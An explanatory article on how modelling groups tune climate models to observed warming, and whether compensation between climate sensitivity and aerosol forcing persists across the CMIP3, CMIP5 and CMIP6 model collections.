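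Those two sensitivities come from one model with one set of equations, yet they span about half the range of the whole CMIP collection. Because the group chose the settings for their contrast, the experiment shows that such settings exist but not how common they are. The model also had to match only present-day conditions, not the warming since the nineteenth century.

Choosing among models from different groups can also leave a question open. In *Temperature variability projections remain uncertain*, Suarez-Gutierrez and Maher (2025) report that future temperature variability remains uncertain even among the best-performing models.

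### When the target fixes the answer

Some questions have the same answer in all the tuned models. Knutti's example is warming over the next few decades, which hardly depends on the strength of aerosol cooling as long as the ratio of aerosol to greenhouse forcing stays roughly the same.

In the worked example on past warming, two imaginary models have both warmed by 0.7 °C, though with different total forcings. If greenhouse and aerosol forcing both grow by a fifth, total forcing also grows by a fifth in each model. Provided that ocean heat uptake grows by the same fraction, both models will have warmed by about 0.84 °C. This near-term forecast is the past warming scaled up, so models that agree on past warming must also agree on the forecast. When the aerosols disappear, the scaling no longer holds and the two models diverge. The same tuned models can therefore be reliable on one question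 about future warming and not on another.

The experiment in Paris provides a less certain example. After an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the less sensitive version took 65 years to warm by 5.5 °C and the more sensitive one took 17. Once each had warmed that much, however, their maps of regional warming looked much alike. Hourdin and colleagues suggest treating the amount of global warming and its regional pattern as separate sources of uncertainty. But the two versions share the same equations and the same ocean and land settings, which may explain why their maps are similar. A model with a different design might have a different pattern.

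Past warming can also narrow long-range projections considerably. *Transferring climate change physical knowledge* trained neural networks on CMIP6 simulations and then fitted them to observed temperatures. For a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario, the original models projected 2.28 to 4.13 °C of warming by 2098. The fitted networks projected 2.36 to 3.03 °C, a range about a third as wide. With a single target, the residual-spread formula would require a correlation of about 0.93 for a reduction of that size. The networks learned from a whole temperature record, so one correlation does not fully describe them. But if their range is right, past warming constrains future warming far more tightly than Kiehl's comparison might suggest.

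### Agreement on a wrong answer

A link strong enough to narrow the answers also passes on any error in the target. In the linear case, if the target is wrong by one standard deviation of the untuned models, the average off-target answer moves by $\rho$ standard deviations. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, the whole group shifts by 0.9 while its spread shrinks to 0.44. The correct answer then lies about two of the new standard deviations from the group's average, and the models look more certain than before. With a correlation of 0.3, the same error would hardly matter.

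The observed warming trend may contain such an error. Liang, Gillett and Monahan (2024), in *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming*, point out that natural variability in the eastern tropical Pacific has reduced the observed trend in recent decades. Selecting models that match this trend will therefore tend to favour projections that are too low. When Liang and colleagues removed the Pacific's influence before comparing models with observations, the projected range became higher and narrower. They found that warming was likely to exceed 2 °C under a low-emissions scenario, which the IPCC had judged unlikely. The neural networks' narrow range could have the same bias, unless the fitting separated the Pacific's contribution from the long-term trend.

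Models can also share an error because they omit the same process. Only seven of the 23 CMIP3 models that Knutti examined included the brightening of clouds by aerosols, and only five included a further effect of aerosols on clouds. Simulations that included the cloud effects gave a total aerosol forcing of around −1.5 watts per square metre, compared with about −0.5 for the direct effect in the CMIP3 models.

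Knutti added the missing cooling to his simplified model. An extra −0.5 watts per square metre was enough to spoil the match with past warming, and an extra −1.0 cut the simulated warming over the century to about half of what was observed. To restore the match after the smaller change, he had to raise the average climate sensitivity from 3.2 °C to 5.2 °C, which made the projected long-term warming much larger. He thought the true aerosol effect was more likely to be small, and some comparisons with satellite data supported him. But if it was large, most of the models had reproduced past warming while leaving out a major source of cooling.

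Averaging the models would not have exposed the omission, because an error they all share remains in the average. Breiman recommended combining many equally good models because their individual differences partly cancel, which improves the predictions. A modeller can sometimes see a shared error by comparing the models' predictions of the target with its measured value. Beven describes sets of acceptable models whose predictions all fall on the same side of that value. Modellers can't yet make this comparison for warming in 2100, because it hasn't been measured.

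## How does the observed warming get into climate models?

A climate model calculates temperatures from its equations and the forcing that modellers supply, rather than taking the twentieth century's observed warming as an input. But modellers know how much the world has warmed, and that knowledge can affect their decisions. They can adjust a model until its simulated past matches the record. They can also adjust its sensitivity or aerosol cooling without simulating the past, because they know roughly which values will give a match. Their knowledge of the warming can also influence which forcing data they choose, which uncertain processes they include, and which version or run they submit.

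### What modelling centres report

Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in August and September 2014, taking one answer from each. Eight centres (35 per cent) considered twentieth-century warming a very important or decisive target, while seven (30 per cent) did not consider it at all. The centres agreed much more about the planet's energy balance, which 70 per cent called decisive. All of them were taking part in a meeting on tuning, so they may have been more comfortable with the practice than the field as a whole.

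About a fifth of the centres used simulations of the twentieth century when they adjusted parameters. According to *Practice and philosophy of climate* (2017), a blog post by a journal editor who handles papers on climate modelling, groups do not rerun the century again and again, changing a parameter each time until the simulated warming matches the observed warming. This would take a great deal of computing, because after each change the model's ocean needs centuries of simulated time to settle before the historical run can start. The editor had, however, seen groups simulate the twentieth century at an early stage, get a poor result and redesign parts of the model.

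*Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers* (Schmidt, Bader and colleagues, 2017) prompted the post. It reports that none of the six centres used the historical temperature trend directly as a tuning target or tuned its model to a preconceived climate sensitivity. It uses "tuning" in the narrow sense, which excludes changes to a model's structure. Several centres still made decisions that depended in some way on the observed warming. The table covers the four centres that concentrate on long-term climate. The other two, which mainly produce weather and seasonal forecasts, used neither the trend nor aerosol forcing in tuning.

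| Centre | Use of the warming record | Treatment of aerosol forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy (DOE) | The simulated present must be warmer than the pre-industrial climate | Adjusted if the cooling through clouds exceeds 1.5 W/m² |
| Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) | No direct use, but the ratio of forcing to sensitivity had to stay near that of the previous model | No separate limit; the result was about −1.6 W/m² |
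| NASA GISS | None | Cooling through clouds set to 1 W/m² in some runs and left free in others |
| NCAR | A reasonable trend was a condition for an earlier model, without specific tuning | Total cooling limited to about 1.5 W/m² |

DOE, GFDL and NCAR also tuned their models to the present-day energy imbalance, the net flow of heat into the planet, which should be between about 0.5 and 1 watt per square metre. This target contains some information about climate change, since the planet would be close to balance if the forcing had not changed. But it only loosely constrains the simulated past. GFDL's atmosphere model had an imbalance of 0.8 with prescribed observed sea temperatures, but only 0.4 with a simulated ocean.

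### Tuning climate sensitivity in Hamburg

The best-documented case of explicit tuning comes from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. After submitting its model to CMIP5, the institute found programming errors that affected energy conservation and the treatment of partly cloudy grid boxes. Its modellers finished a corrected atmosphere model in October 2013. Mauritsen and Roeckner report that soon afterwards they found its estimated climate sensitivity was about 7 °C, twice that of its predecessor. In the corrected model, low clouds over the tropical oceans disappeared rapidly as the simulated world warmed, which let in more sunlight.

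The predecessor, with a sensitivity of 3.5 °C, had already warmed more than observed over the twentieth century, so the corrected model was bound to do worse. The team did not want to put the errors back. Stronger aerosol cooling could have offset some of the extra warming, but the team had no plans at the time to add further aerosol effects, and an adjustable aerosol scheme became available only later. They therefore set out to lower the sensitivity itself, aiming for 3 °C, and discussed rejecting any model above 4 °C. They would probably also have rejected a model below 2 °C, although they never got much below 3 °C. Mauritsen and Roeckner say that the target reflected the team's collective experience in 2014 rather than a detailed calculation of the sensitivity needed to match the temperature record.

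Measuring climate sensitivity the usual way was too slow for this work. Modellers first let the coupled atmosphere and ocean settle for hundreds or thousands of simulated years, which takes weeks or months of real time. They then quadruple the carbon dioxide, run the model for another 150 simulated years and extrapolate to the eventual warming.

The team instead ran only the atmosphere, once with observed sea surface temperatures and once with the sea surface 4 °C warmer everywhere. Dividing the change in the planet's energy balance by the 4 °C of warming gave an estimate of the feedback parameter, $\lambda$. This estimate is not exact, partly because the sea ice stays fixed and the poles don't warm more than the tropics. The team therefore used it only to compare new versions with the old model, whose sensitivity they knew:

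$$S_{\text{new}} \approx S_{\text{old}}\,\frac{\lambda_{\text{old}}}{\lambda_{\text{new}}}$$

In the corrected model, $\lambda$ was about half its old value, so the formula gave a sensitivity of 7 °C, double the old 3.5 °C. Ten simulated years were more than enough for each run, and both could finish overnight. The team later checked one version with the full method, which gave 4.8 °C, close to the estimate of nearly 5 °C.

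The most effective control by far was the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the air around them. When mixing is weak, rising air reaches higher and loses more of its water as rain. Nearly all the low cloud that affected sunlight in the corrected model was in the lowest kilometre, and convection dried this layer as the climate warmed. Stronger mixing left more moisture between one and three kilometres up, where more cloud could form. Warming then reduced cloud in the lower layer but increased it in the upper one, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

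Raising the mixing rate tenfold could largely undo the jump in sensitivity, but other changes during development pushed the estimate back up to nearly 5 °C. The team identified the parameters responsible and reset them. The next version had sea ice that was too thin and too little rain over tropical land, faults that some of those parameters had corrected before the reset. The modellers reached a workable compromise after making low cloud form more readily beneath a layer of warmer air. The final sensitivity was about 2.8 °C.

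The team then compared observations with 100 historical simulations and ten more from a slightly later version of the model. On average, the simulations followed the long-term warming very closely. The modellers had tuned only the overall sensitivity, and Mauritsen and Roeckner warn that the individual cloud feedbacks may differ from independent estimates.

Keeping the sensitivity of 7 °C and adding stronger aerosol cooling would not have worked as well. When Mauritsen and Roeckner tried this combination in their simplified model, the later twentieth century was too cold, because aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse forcing kept rising. Ocean heat uptake would not have revealed the compensation. In 2011, the planet's energy imbalance was 0.80 watts per square metre in this version and 0.76 in the standard one, both within the uncertainty of the observed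 0.71 ± 0.10. The shape of the temperature curve was therefore a better test than the total warming or the heat uptake.

### Tuning aerosol cooling at GFDL

AM3, an atmosphere model from GFDL in Princeton, was the laboratory's first to include the effects of aerosols on clouds, and nobody knew how strong those effects would be. Published estimates reached −3 watts per square metre, enough to cancel the whole forcing from greenhouse gases. When GFDL's modellers added the effects to their previous atmosphere model, they got −2.3. A model with such strong aerosol cooling could hardly have reproduced the observed warming.

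The modellers used a shortcut that Held, a climate scientist at GFDL, explains on his blog (Held 2016). They estimated the total forcing by changing greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences from pre-industrial to present-day values while keeping sea temperatures fixed. A second experiment with a warmer sea surface, like the one in Hamburg, gave the extra heat the planet loses per degree of warming. Dividing the forcing by this heat loss per degree gives a rough idea of the size of the warming since pre-industrial times. This is the earlier warming formula without ocean heat uptake.

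GFDL's previous coupled model had simulated past warming reasonably well, so the modellers used its ratio of forcing to heat shed as a guide and chose a version of AM3 whose ratio was about 15 per cent lower. They made this choice before anyone had simulated the twentieth century with the new model. It limited how forcing and sensitivity could combine, though it set neither separately. Held asks whether rejecting a change because it would push this ratio the wrong way counts as tuning to past warming, and in the broad sense of tuning, it does.

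The shortcut was not very accurate in this case. According to Schmidt and colleagues, CM3, the coupled model built on AM3, warmed less than observed, while the earlier CM2.1 had warmed more. After GFDL had finalized the version of CM3 for CMIP5, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy built two alternatives that differed mainly in the size at which cloud droplets begin to turn into rain. *Models on and off the catwalk part five* (2017), a post on the blog Science of Doom, quotes their finding that the present-day climate was nearly indistinguishable among the versions, although the aerosol effect on clouds differed by as much as 1.2 watts per square metre. As a result, the simulated temperature history of the twentieth century differed significantly among them.

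The version with the weakest aerosol cooling matched the observed warming best, but its droplets turned to rain at a smaller size than cloud measurements support. Whether modellers would choose this version depends on whether they give priority to the temperature record or to cloud measurements. Held would give the temperature record a lot of weight and accept some conflict with other observations. According to Mauritsen and Roeckner, GFDL later tuned both the aerosol forcing and the sensitivity of a model with the temperature record in mind.

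### Choosing forcing data and processes

A group can also influence simulated warming through the forcing data it uses. The CMIP6 organisers recommended common datasets for greenhouse gases, aerosols, sunlight and land use. Not all institutions followed the recommendation (Bodas-Salcedo, Gregory and colleagues, 2023, *Assessment of large-scale indices of surface temperature during the historical period*). Common data reduce this influence but don't remove it, because two models can calculate different amounts of cooling from the same emissions.

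Decisions about which processes to include can have a larger effect. Knutti suspected that past warming guided such decisions, and Mauritsen and Roeckner offer some support for this. They say that modellers in Hamburg long saw little reason to include the complicated and uncertain effects of aerosols on clouds, because the simulated warming looked reasonable without them.

A group can tune a model to the observed warming without changing anything. Before CMIP5, the Hamburg modellers decided not to change the parameters they thought would alter cloud feedbacks. Hourdin and colleagues count stopping changes to a sensitive parameter because the model already fits the past well as a way of improving the match. A list of adjustments would omit such a decision, even though the group might have kept experimenting if the fit had been poor.

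### Choosing a version or a run

The Hamburg version with a sensitivity of 7 °C never became a finished model. If other groups also drop their most sensitive versions, archives such as CMIP will contain fewer of them than model development produces. Mauritsen and Roeckner compared the sensitivities of the CMIP3 and CMIP5 models with the distribution they would expect if forcing and feedbacks varied at random, and found fewer high values than expected. This could be due to discarded versions or the small number of models, or the assumption of random variation may be wrong for very sensitive models. Discarding versions can also create compensation, as in the dice example.

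Some groups apply only a loose standard. In a comment on the blog RealClimate, the climate scientist Julia Hargreaves recalled that modellers in Japan threw out a model only if its simulated past was embarrassingly bad, because the historical run took too much computing time for them to do more. Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues report that the modellers of E3SM, the US Department of Energy's entry for CMIP6, made a historical run with a nearly final version and changed nothing in response.

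A group can also choose among several runs of the same finished model. Runs that start from different points have different natural variability, which typically changes the warming over a century by about 0.1 °C in either direction. The Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace (IPSL) did not use historical simulations to develop its CMIP6 model, but it chose which of about twelve historical runs to list first based on a few observed features of the period. This choice did not affect the model's climate sensitivity. But a researcher who uses only the first run from each model compares a selected IPSL run with runs that other groups may not have selected.

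### Keeping the record for testing

Gavin Schmidt (2016) explains in *Tuning in to climate models*, a RealClimate post, that many groups try to keep the temperature trend out of tuning so that they can test the finished model against it. He puts the share of such groups at about half, more than the 30 per cent of respondents to Hourdin and colleagues' survey who would not consider past warming at all. At GISS, which he directs, modellers do not tune for climate sensitivity or for performance in historical simulations.

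Held was responding to a news article in the journal *Science* that said nearly every model had been "calibrated precisely" to twentieth-century records and quoted him as saying, "It's fair to say all models have tuned it." Gavin Schmidt replied that simulated warming between 1900 and 1999 ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C in the CMIP5 models, far too wide a range for precise tuning. Held did not remember using the word "precisely" and restated his view more cautiously. He thinks it is reasonable to assume that models that fit the record well have been tuned to it somewhat, at least implicitly, because aerosol forcing and climate sensitivity remain so uncertain.

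These positions are closer than the quotations suggest. If results vary widely across the whole collection, the groups can't all have fitted the observed warming tightly, but many may have loosely selected for it and a few may have tuned to it deliberately. Held's claim also concerns only the models that fit well. He asks whether a group that gets a good match on the first attempt was lucky, and whether accepting that match without exploring other possibilities is itself implicit tuning. The journal editor slightly preferred Held's wording, but thought that calling the models untuned might be close enough to the truth, because the tuning was limited and the models matched the data imperfectly.

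Modellers disagree more sharply about sensitivity. Gavin Schmidt thought they were probably justified in avoiding a sensitivity of 7 °C, which other evidence rules out, but not in tuning towards a specific value within the accepted range. Mauritsen and Roeckner reply that their real target was the temperature record and that they changed the sensitivity only to match it. In practice, though, the team tuned the model using an estimate of its sensitivity and aimed for 3 °C. The final 2.8 °C therefore largely reflects the modellers' prior judgement, and it would be a mistake to count it as an independent estimate of the real climate's sensitivity.

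In the conference abstract *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model*, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2015) argued that some tuning to observed warming is "practically unavoidable" and in many cases might as well be explicit. Modellers who tune explicitly can report the target and what they changed to reach it, which they can hardly do if they haven't noticed the influence of observed warming.

The Met Office Hadley Centre in Britain has moved in this direction. Its development protocol used to exclude historical simulations from tuning. Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues, most of whom work at the centre, say it did not tune its CMIP6 models to the historical record. But its modellers made several improvements to ensure that the total present-day forcing was positive. This is a weak condition, but a model without positive forcing could not have reproduced the observed warming.

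At a 2020 workshop, the model's users identified its simulation of past temperature as one of its key errors. The centre set up a group to improve the simulation, and a later review of the protocol added a small set of historical simulations near the end of development, when modellers can still make changes in response to the results. Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues designed a statistical test of past temperature as a first step. They caution that a model can pass the test because errors in its forcing and feedbacks cancel.

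## Do newer climate models still match the past for different reasons?

In CMIP5 and CMIP6, the collections that followed CMIP3, the models that match past warming well still tend to combine a strong response with weak forcing, or a weak response with strong forcing. The pattern is less clear when all the models in each collection are included, and researchers who looked for it in CMIP6 reached opposite conclusions. Many of the newer models also fail to reproduce the observed warming, most visibly in the middle of the twentieth century.

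### The pattern in CMIP5

Forster, Andrews and colleagues (2013) repeated Kiehl's comparison with 23 CMIP5 models in *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios*. To calculate each model's forcing, they first measured how much extra heat the planet shed per degree of warming in a simulation with suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide. They then entered this rate into the energy balance behind Kiehl's curve, together with the model's historical warming and heat uptake. The resulting forcing includes the cloud changes that occur within days of a change in carbon dioxide or aerosols, before the ocean has had time to warm.

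In the CMIP5 models, the forcing in 2003 ranged from 0.8 to 2.5 watts per square metre, and climate sensitivity from 2.1 to 4.7 °C. The correlation between the two was −0.41, compared with about −0.5 in CMIP3. Forster and colleagues reported that the relation was not significant and saw no sign that groups had adjusted aerosol forcing to reproduce the observed trend. But with 23 models, a correlation of −0.41 falls only just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, so CMIP5 differs less from CMIP3 than the non-significant result suggests.

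Their other correlation is better evidence against tuning. Past warming depends more directly on a model's transient climate response than on its eventual warming. If groups had adjusted forcing to match the temperature record, forcing should have correlated more strongly with the transient response, but that correlation was only −0.11.

The next table shows how much of the variation in forcing in each collection is explained by an inverse relation with sensitivity, like the one Kiehl proposed.

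| Collection | Variation in forcing explained |
|---|---|
| Kiehl's models | 50% |
| CMIP3 | 24% |
| CMIP5, all models | 19% |
| CMIP5, only models that match the observed trend | 74% |

For the last row, Forster and colleagues kept only the models that warmed by between 0.56 and 0.92 °C from 1906 to 2005, the range consistent with observations. These models lie almost exactly on Kiehl's curve. Most of the others had stronger forcing and warmed too much.

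Four individual models show how loosely the whole collection followed the pattern.

| Model | Climate sensitivity (°C) | Forcing in 2003 (W/m²) | Warming by 2003 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HadGEM2-ES | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| FGOALS-s2 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| GISS-E2-R | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| INM-CM4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

HadGEM2-ES and GISS-E2-R fit Kiehl's description, but the more sensitive model has so much weaker forcing that it warmed less than half as much as the other. FGOALS-s2 combines high sensitivity with strong forcing and warmed far more than the real world. Across the collection of models, differences in forcing accounted for about half of the variation in warming by 2003.

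Some of these differences came from greenhouse gases rather than aerosols. In simulations with greenhouse gases alone, the forcing in 2003 was 2.4 ± 0.8 watts per square metre, and this uncertainty was almost as large as that for all other human influences combined. One reason is that clouds respond quickly to carbon dioxide itself, and the size of that response varies between models. The more sensitive CMIP5 models also tended to have weaker forcing from carbon dioxide, which brought their past warming closer to that of the other models regardless of aerosols.

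This offset may have disappeared in the next generation of models, CMIP6. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks Responsible for Larger Range* compares forcing with the feedback from clouds' effect on sunlight, using simulations with fixed sea temperatures. Models with a more positive feedback had weaker forcing in CMIP5 but slightly stronger forcing in CMIP6, which helps explain why sensitivity varies more among CMIP6 models. The result depends on how researchers define forcing, especially in CMIP6.

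As in Crook and Forster's analysis, an error in a model's estimated feedbacks also distorts its calculated forcing, which can make the model appear to fit Kiehl's pattern. Forster and colleagues tested the method on an older GFDL model by comparing its forcing estimate with one from simulations that prescribed the observed sea temperatures, and the two agreed very well. But one model is a limited check, and the true relation in CMIP5 could be weaker still.

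The conference abstract *Observational Constraint of Aerosol Effects on the CMIP5 Inter-model Spread* describes the same generation differently. It calls the simulated warming of the past 150 years "quite consistent" across models and attributes this partly to aerosol effects on clouds that offset errors in greenhouse warming. Some models may well have had such an offset, but Forster and colleagues list warming by 2003 ranging from 0.3 to 1.8 °C, so the models as a group can't have been very consistent.

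### Opposite findings in CMIP6

CMIP6 ought to be a good place to look for compensation, because its models differ more in sensitivity. Lewis (2021), in *Compensation between cloud feedback + ECS and aerosol-cloud forcing in CMIP6 models*, a blog post, gives a range of 1.8 to 5.5 °C, compared with 2.0 to 4.7 °C in CMIP5. (ECS is short for effective climate sensitivity, the usual estimate from 150 years of simulation.)

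Smith, Kramer and colleagues (2020), in *Effective radiative forcing and adjustments in CMIP6 models*, measured aerosol forcing in 17 of these models. Modelling groups ran only the atmosphere and kept sea temperatures fixed, as GFDL had done with AM3. They simulated at least 30 years under 1850 conditions and repeated the simulation with 2014 aerosols.

The aerosol forcing ranged from −0.63 to −1.37 watts per square metre. It had no significant correlation with sensitivity (0.12) or the transient response (0.26), and neither did total human forcing. The correlation between aerosol forcing and sensitivity would have been negative if the sensitive models had relied on strong aerosol cooling. Smith and colleagues found little evidence that groups had systematically tuned sensitivity or aerosol forcing to recreate the observed warming.

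Six months later, Wang, Soden and colleagues (2021), in *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models*, reported a strong offset. They studied 30 models and concentrated on clouds. Their first quantity was cloud feedback, the change in the planet's energy balance that clouds cause for each degree of warming. They calculated it from simulations with quadrupled carbon dioxide. The second was the effect of aerosols on clouds in the historical simulations, which they obtained by subtraction:

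$$\Delta R_{\text{aer}} = \Delta R_{\text{tot}} - \alpha\,\Delta T$$

Here $\Delta R_{\text{tot}}$ is the total change that clouds cause in the energy balance, and $\Delta T$ is the global warming. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the cloud response per degree in a simulation where only carbon dioxide rises, by 1 per cent a year. Multiplying $\alpha$ by $\Delta T$ gives the part of the cloud change that warming alone would produce. The remainder, $\Delta R_{\text{aer}}$, is what Wang and colleagues attribute to aerosols, including the effect of wind shifts on clouds far from the pollution.

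Models with more positive cloud feedback had stronger aerosol cooling through clouds (r² = 0.60, meaning that differences in one account for 60 per cent of the variation in the other). In the nine models with the most positive feedback, clouds on balance cooled the planet between 1950 and 2000, even though they strongly amplify the warming from carbon dioxide. In the nine with the least positive feedback, aerosols hardly changed the clouds' effect.

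Four of the nine models with the strongest feedback came from a single modelling centre, so the pattern might have reflected one family of closely related models. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only one model from each of 20 institutions. According to Lewis, r² barely changed, at 0.59.

The subtraction can also introduce an error. If $\alpha$ is too high for a model, $\Delta R_{\text{aer}}$ comes out too negative, and the model appears to have both a strong feedback and strong aerosol cooling. Wang and colleagues found that their values were highly correlated with aerosol-cloud estimates that Smith and colleagues had made by a different method. The aerosol measure therefore seems sound, and the disagreement must have other causes.

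### How both findings can be correct

The two comparisons differ in almost every choice that the researchers made.

| | 17-model comparison | 30-model comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol effect | All aerosol forcing | Effect through clouds only |
| Period | 2014 | Average of 1950–2000 |
| Sea temperatures | Fixed | Free to change |
| Compared with | Climate sensitivity and transient response | Cloud feedback |
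| Result | r = 0.12 and 0.26, not significant | r² = 0.60, in the compensating direction |

Part of the gap comes from comparing aerosol cooling with sensitivity rather than with cloud feedback. Lewis reports that in the 20-institution sample, r² between sensitivity and the aerosol effect on clouds was only 0.26. Cloud feedback is the main source of differences in sensitivity between models, but other feedbacks and the strength of carbon dioxide forcing also contribute.

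Sensitivity is also hard to measure. In *Climate Sensitivity of GFDL's CM4.0*, Winton, Adcroft and colleagues (2020) got 4.0 °C for one CMIP6 model using the usual 150-year estimate, but 5.0 °C when they extended the simulation to 300 years and left out the first 50. If errors of this size vary from model to model, they will weaken any correlation with sensitivity.

The result also depends on whether a study measures all aerosol forcing or only the part that acts through clouds. Clouds account for about 78 per cent of aerosol forcing in the models that Smith and colleagues examined, and the rest comes mainly from particles that scatter or absorb sunlight directly. Wang and colleagues found that the models with strong cloud feedback had slightly weaker direct cooling, which partly hides the offset in the total. Two models can also reach a similar total with different contributions from clouds.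 *The role of anthropogenic aerosols in the anomalous cooling* (2021) puts that contribution at between 64 and 87 per cent, depending on the model.

The dates matter because, as *Energy Budget Constraints on the Time History of Aerosol Forcing* (2021) describes, the way aerosol forcing changed over time varies considerably among CMIP6 models. A model could have had strong aerosol cooling in 1970 and only average cooling in 2014. If its developers had tuned it to the temperature record, they would have been matching the whole period, so a measurement for 2014 could easily miss the effect of the tuning.

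Finally, the smaller sample may have missed a real relation. With 17 models, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.48 to be significant. Smith and colleagues note that E3SM, which did not run the aerosol experiment, would probably have had stronger aerosol forcing than any model in their sample. Wang and colleagues add that many models in that sample reproduce past warming less well, so compensation is less expected in them. Still, the correlation Smith and colleagues found was weakly positive, not just too small, so sample size alone probably doesn't explain it.

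Together, the two papers suggest that the offset in CMIP6 is mainly between cloud feedback and aerosol effects on clouds. This offset need not appear as a simple relation between a model's sensitivity and its present-day aerosol forcing, which most readers of Kiehl's paper would look for.

### Tuning, sorting or cloud physics?

Wang and colleagues also ranked the 30 models by how closely their warming from 1880–1909 to 1990–2014 matched observations. The r² between cloud feedback and aerosol cooling through clouds was 0.83 in the 15 closest matches and 0.17 in the other 15. They took this contrast as a sign that tuning to the temperature record might have caused the offset.

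However, splitting models by how well they fit produces this kind of contrast even if nobody has tuned anything. Suppose that cloud feedback and aerosol cooling vary independently across a large collection of models, each following a bell curve, and that they contribute equally to past warming. Suppose also that the average model matches the observations. If a researcher splits the collection into a better-fitting half and a worse-fitting half, the r² between cloud feedback and aerosol cooling will be about 0.56 in the better half and 0.09 in the worse half. If the r² is already 0.60 before the split, it will be about 0.93 in the better half and 0.38 in the worse half.

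The reported values of 0.83 and 0.17 therefore add little to the evidence that models were tuned. The same is true of the CMIP5 models that lie on Kiehl's curve, because Forster and colleagues selected them for matching the observed trend. Selecting models this way is enough to make compensation appear among them, even without tuning. The compensation is still real, and anyone who relies on well-fitting models for projections has to account for it.

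Sorting cannot explain the r² of 0.60 across all 30 models. That relation must have arisen while groups were building their models, whether through deliberate adjustment, abandoning versions that simulated the past badly, or the way the models represent clouds.

Knutti had already suggested that cloud rules might link sensitivity and aerosol cooling. Wang and colleagues considered two more specific versions of the idea. A model's usual cloud cover might make it prone to both a strong feedback and strong aerosol effects. Alternatively, uneven warming between the hemispheres might alter the winds, which would change how aerosols move and how long they stay in the air. They found no evidence for such a link, but comparing finished models is a poor way to separate a physical cause from the modelers' choices.

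Changing a single rule within one model is a better test. In two climate models, faster conversion of cloud droplets into rain goes with stronger aerosol effects on clouds. It also reduces how much water clouds outside the tropics gain as the world warms. Clouds with more water reflect more sunlight, so a smaller gain makes the cloud feedback more positive. One rain setting can therefore strengthen both the feedback and the aerosol cooling, without anyone trying to make them offset each other.

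This doesn't rule out tuning, since a modeller has to choose the rain setting and may consider the temperature record when doing so. But the two effects largely cancel in the simulated past, so the record is little help in choosing.

### Too cold in the middle of the century

The CMIP6 models also match the temperature record less closely than their overall warming suggests. In *Strong aerosol cooling alone does not explain cold-biased mid-century temperatures in CMIP6* (2023), Flynn, Huusko and colleagues compared average temperatures in 1940–1970 with those in 1850–1900. They left out 1963 to 1966, when the eruption of Mount Agung in Indonesia cooled the planet. Their uncertainty range for the observations includes natural variability, which they estimated from 100 simulations with one model.

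| | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 27 | 36 |
| Colder than the observed range | 17 | 31 |
| Within the observed range | 3 | 3 |
| Warmer than the observed range | 7 | 2 |
| Average error (°C) | −0.05 | −0.19 |

The CMIP5 average was close to the observations largely because models that were too warm offset others that were too cold. Only three models in either generation fell within the observed range. The newer models did worse mainly because most of their errors were in the same direction.

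These errors would be hard to explain if most groups had tuned their models precisely to the whole temperature curve. Groups could still have tuned to the total change since the nineteenth century, because the CMIP6 average roughly caught up with the observations after 2000. Mauritsen and Roeckner's simplified model had a similar cold spell when it combined high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling.

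Flynn and her colleagues had suspected that stronger aerosol forcing was the main cause, so they tested this by sorting the CMIP6 models by mid-century temperature. The six warmest models were also the most realistic, and those with data had an average aerosol forcing of −0.59 watts per square metre. The average was −1.09 for the next 15 models and −1.07 for the coldest 15. Weak aerosol forcing thus distinguished the most realistic models from the rest, but aerosol forcing could not explain why some of the rest were much colder than others.

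The effect of aerosols was clearer within a single model. The team ran a coarse version of the Max Planck Institute's model three times at each of three strengths of aerosol effect on clouds. Every increase in strength made the middle of the century colder. The collection of models showed no similar relation, which suggests that other differences between models obscure it. The team checked greenhouse forcing, climate sensitivity, the source of the aerosol data and whether aerosols affected ice clouds, but none of these explained the pattern.

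Flynn and colleagues also describe a proposed explanation that combines several small differences between the generations. Simulations with thirteen CMIP5 models and thirteen CMIP6 models separated the effects of greenhouse gases from other influences. Around 2000, greenhouse gas forcing averaged 2.28 watts per square metre in the CMIP5 models and 1.98 in the CMIP6 models. The CMIP6 models were more sensitive, so they still simulated nearly as much greenhouse warming, 1.24 °C compared with 1.31 °C in the CMIP5 models.

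Higher sensitivity also amplified the cooling from aerosols, which was already slightly stronger in CMIP6 for most of the century. With somewhat less warming and somewhat more cooling, the newer models' temperatures rose less than those of the older models. After about 1990, aerosol cooling weakened while greenhouse forcing kept growing, and the more sensitive models warmed quickly. This account fits the averages well, but it does not explain why individual CMIP6 models differ so much, and the differences in forcing and temperature between the generations are not statistically significant.

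Two single-model experiments also provide evidence against a simple aerosol explanation. CanESM5, a Canadian model, simulated a colder twentieth century with the older CMIP5 aerosol data than with the CMIP6 data. British modellers greatly reduced the cold error in UKESM1 without substantially weakening its present-day aerosol forcing.

### Comparing the two hemispheres

If models reach the same global warming in different ways, researchers need another measure to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues used the difference in warming between the hemispheres. Greenhouse gases spread around the whole planet, but factories and power stations released most of their aerosols in the Northern Hemisphere. Strong aerosol cooling therefore reduces warming more in the north than in the south. A strong response to greenhouse gases can offset this cooling in the global average while still leaving a difference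 between north and south.

The team compared the nine models with the most positive cloud feedback and the nine with the least positive. The two groups' global temperatures differed significantly in only a few scattered years. From 1950 to 2000, however, the groups differed significantly in the contrast in warming between the hemispheres. In the strong-feedback models, the south warmed more than the north, and clouds cooled some northern regions by as much as 4 watts per square metre. The weak-feedback models were closer to the observed contrast.

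The researchers also checked where each observed value ranked among the simulated ones. If a group of models represents reality well, the observations should fall evenly across the group's range over time. The observations did this for the weak-feedback models but not for the strong-feedback ones.

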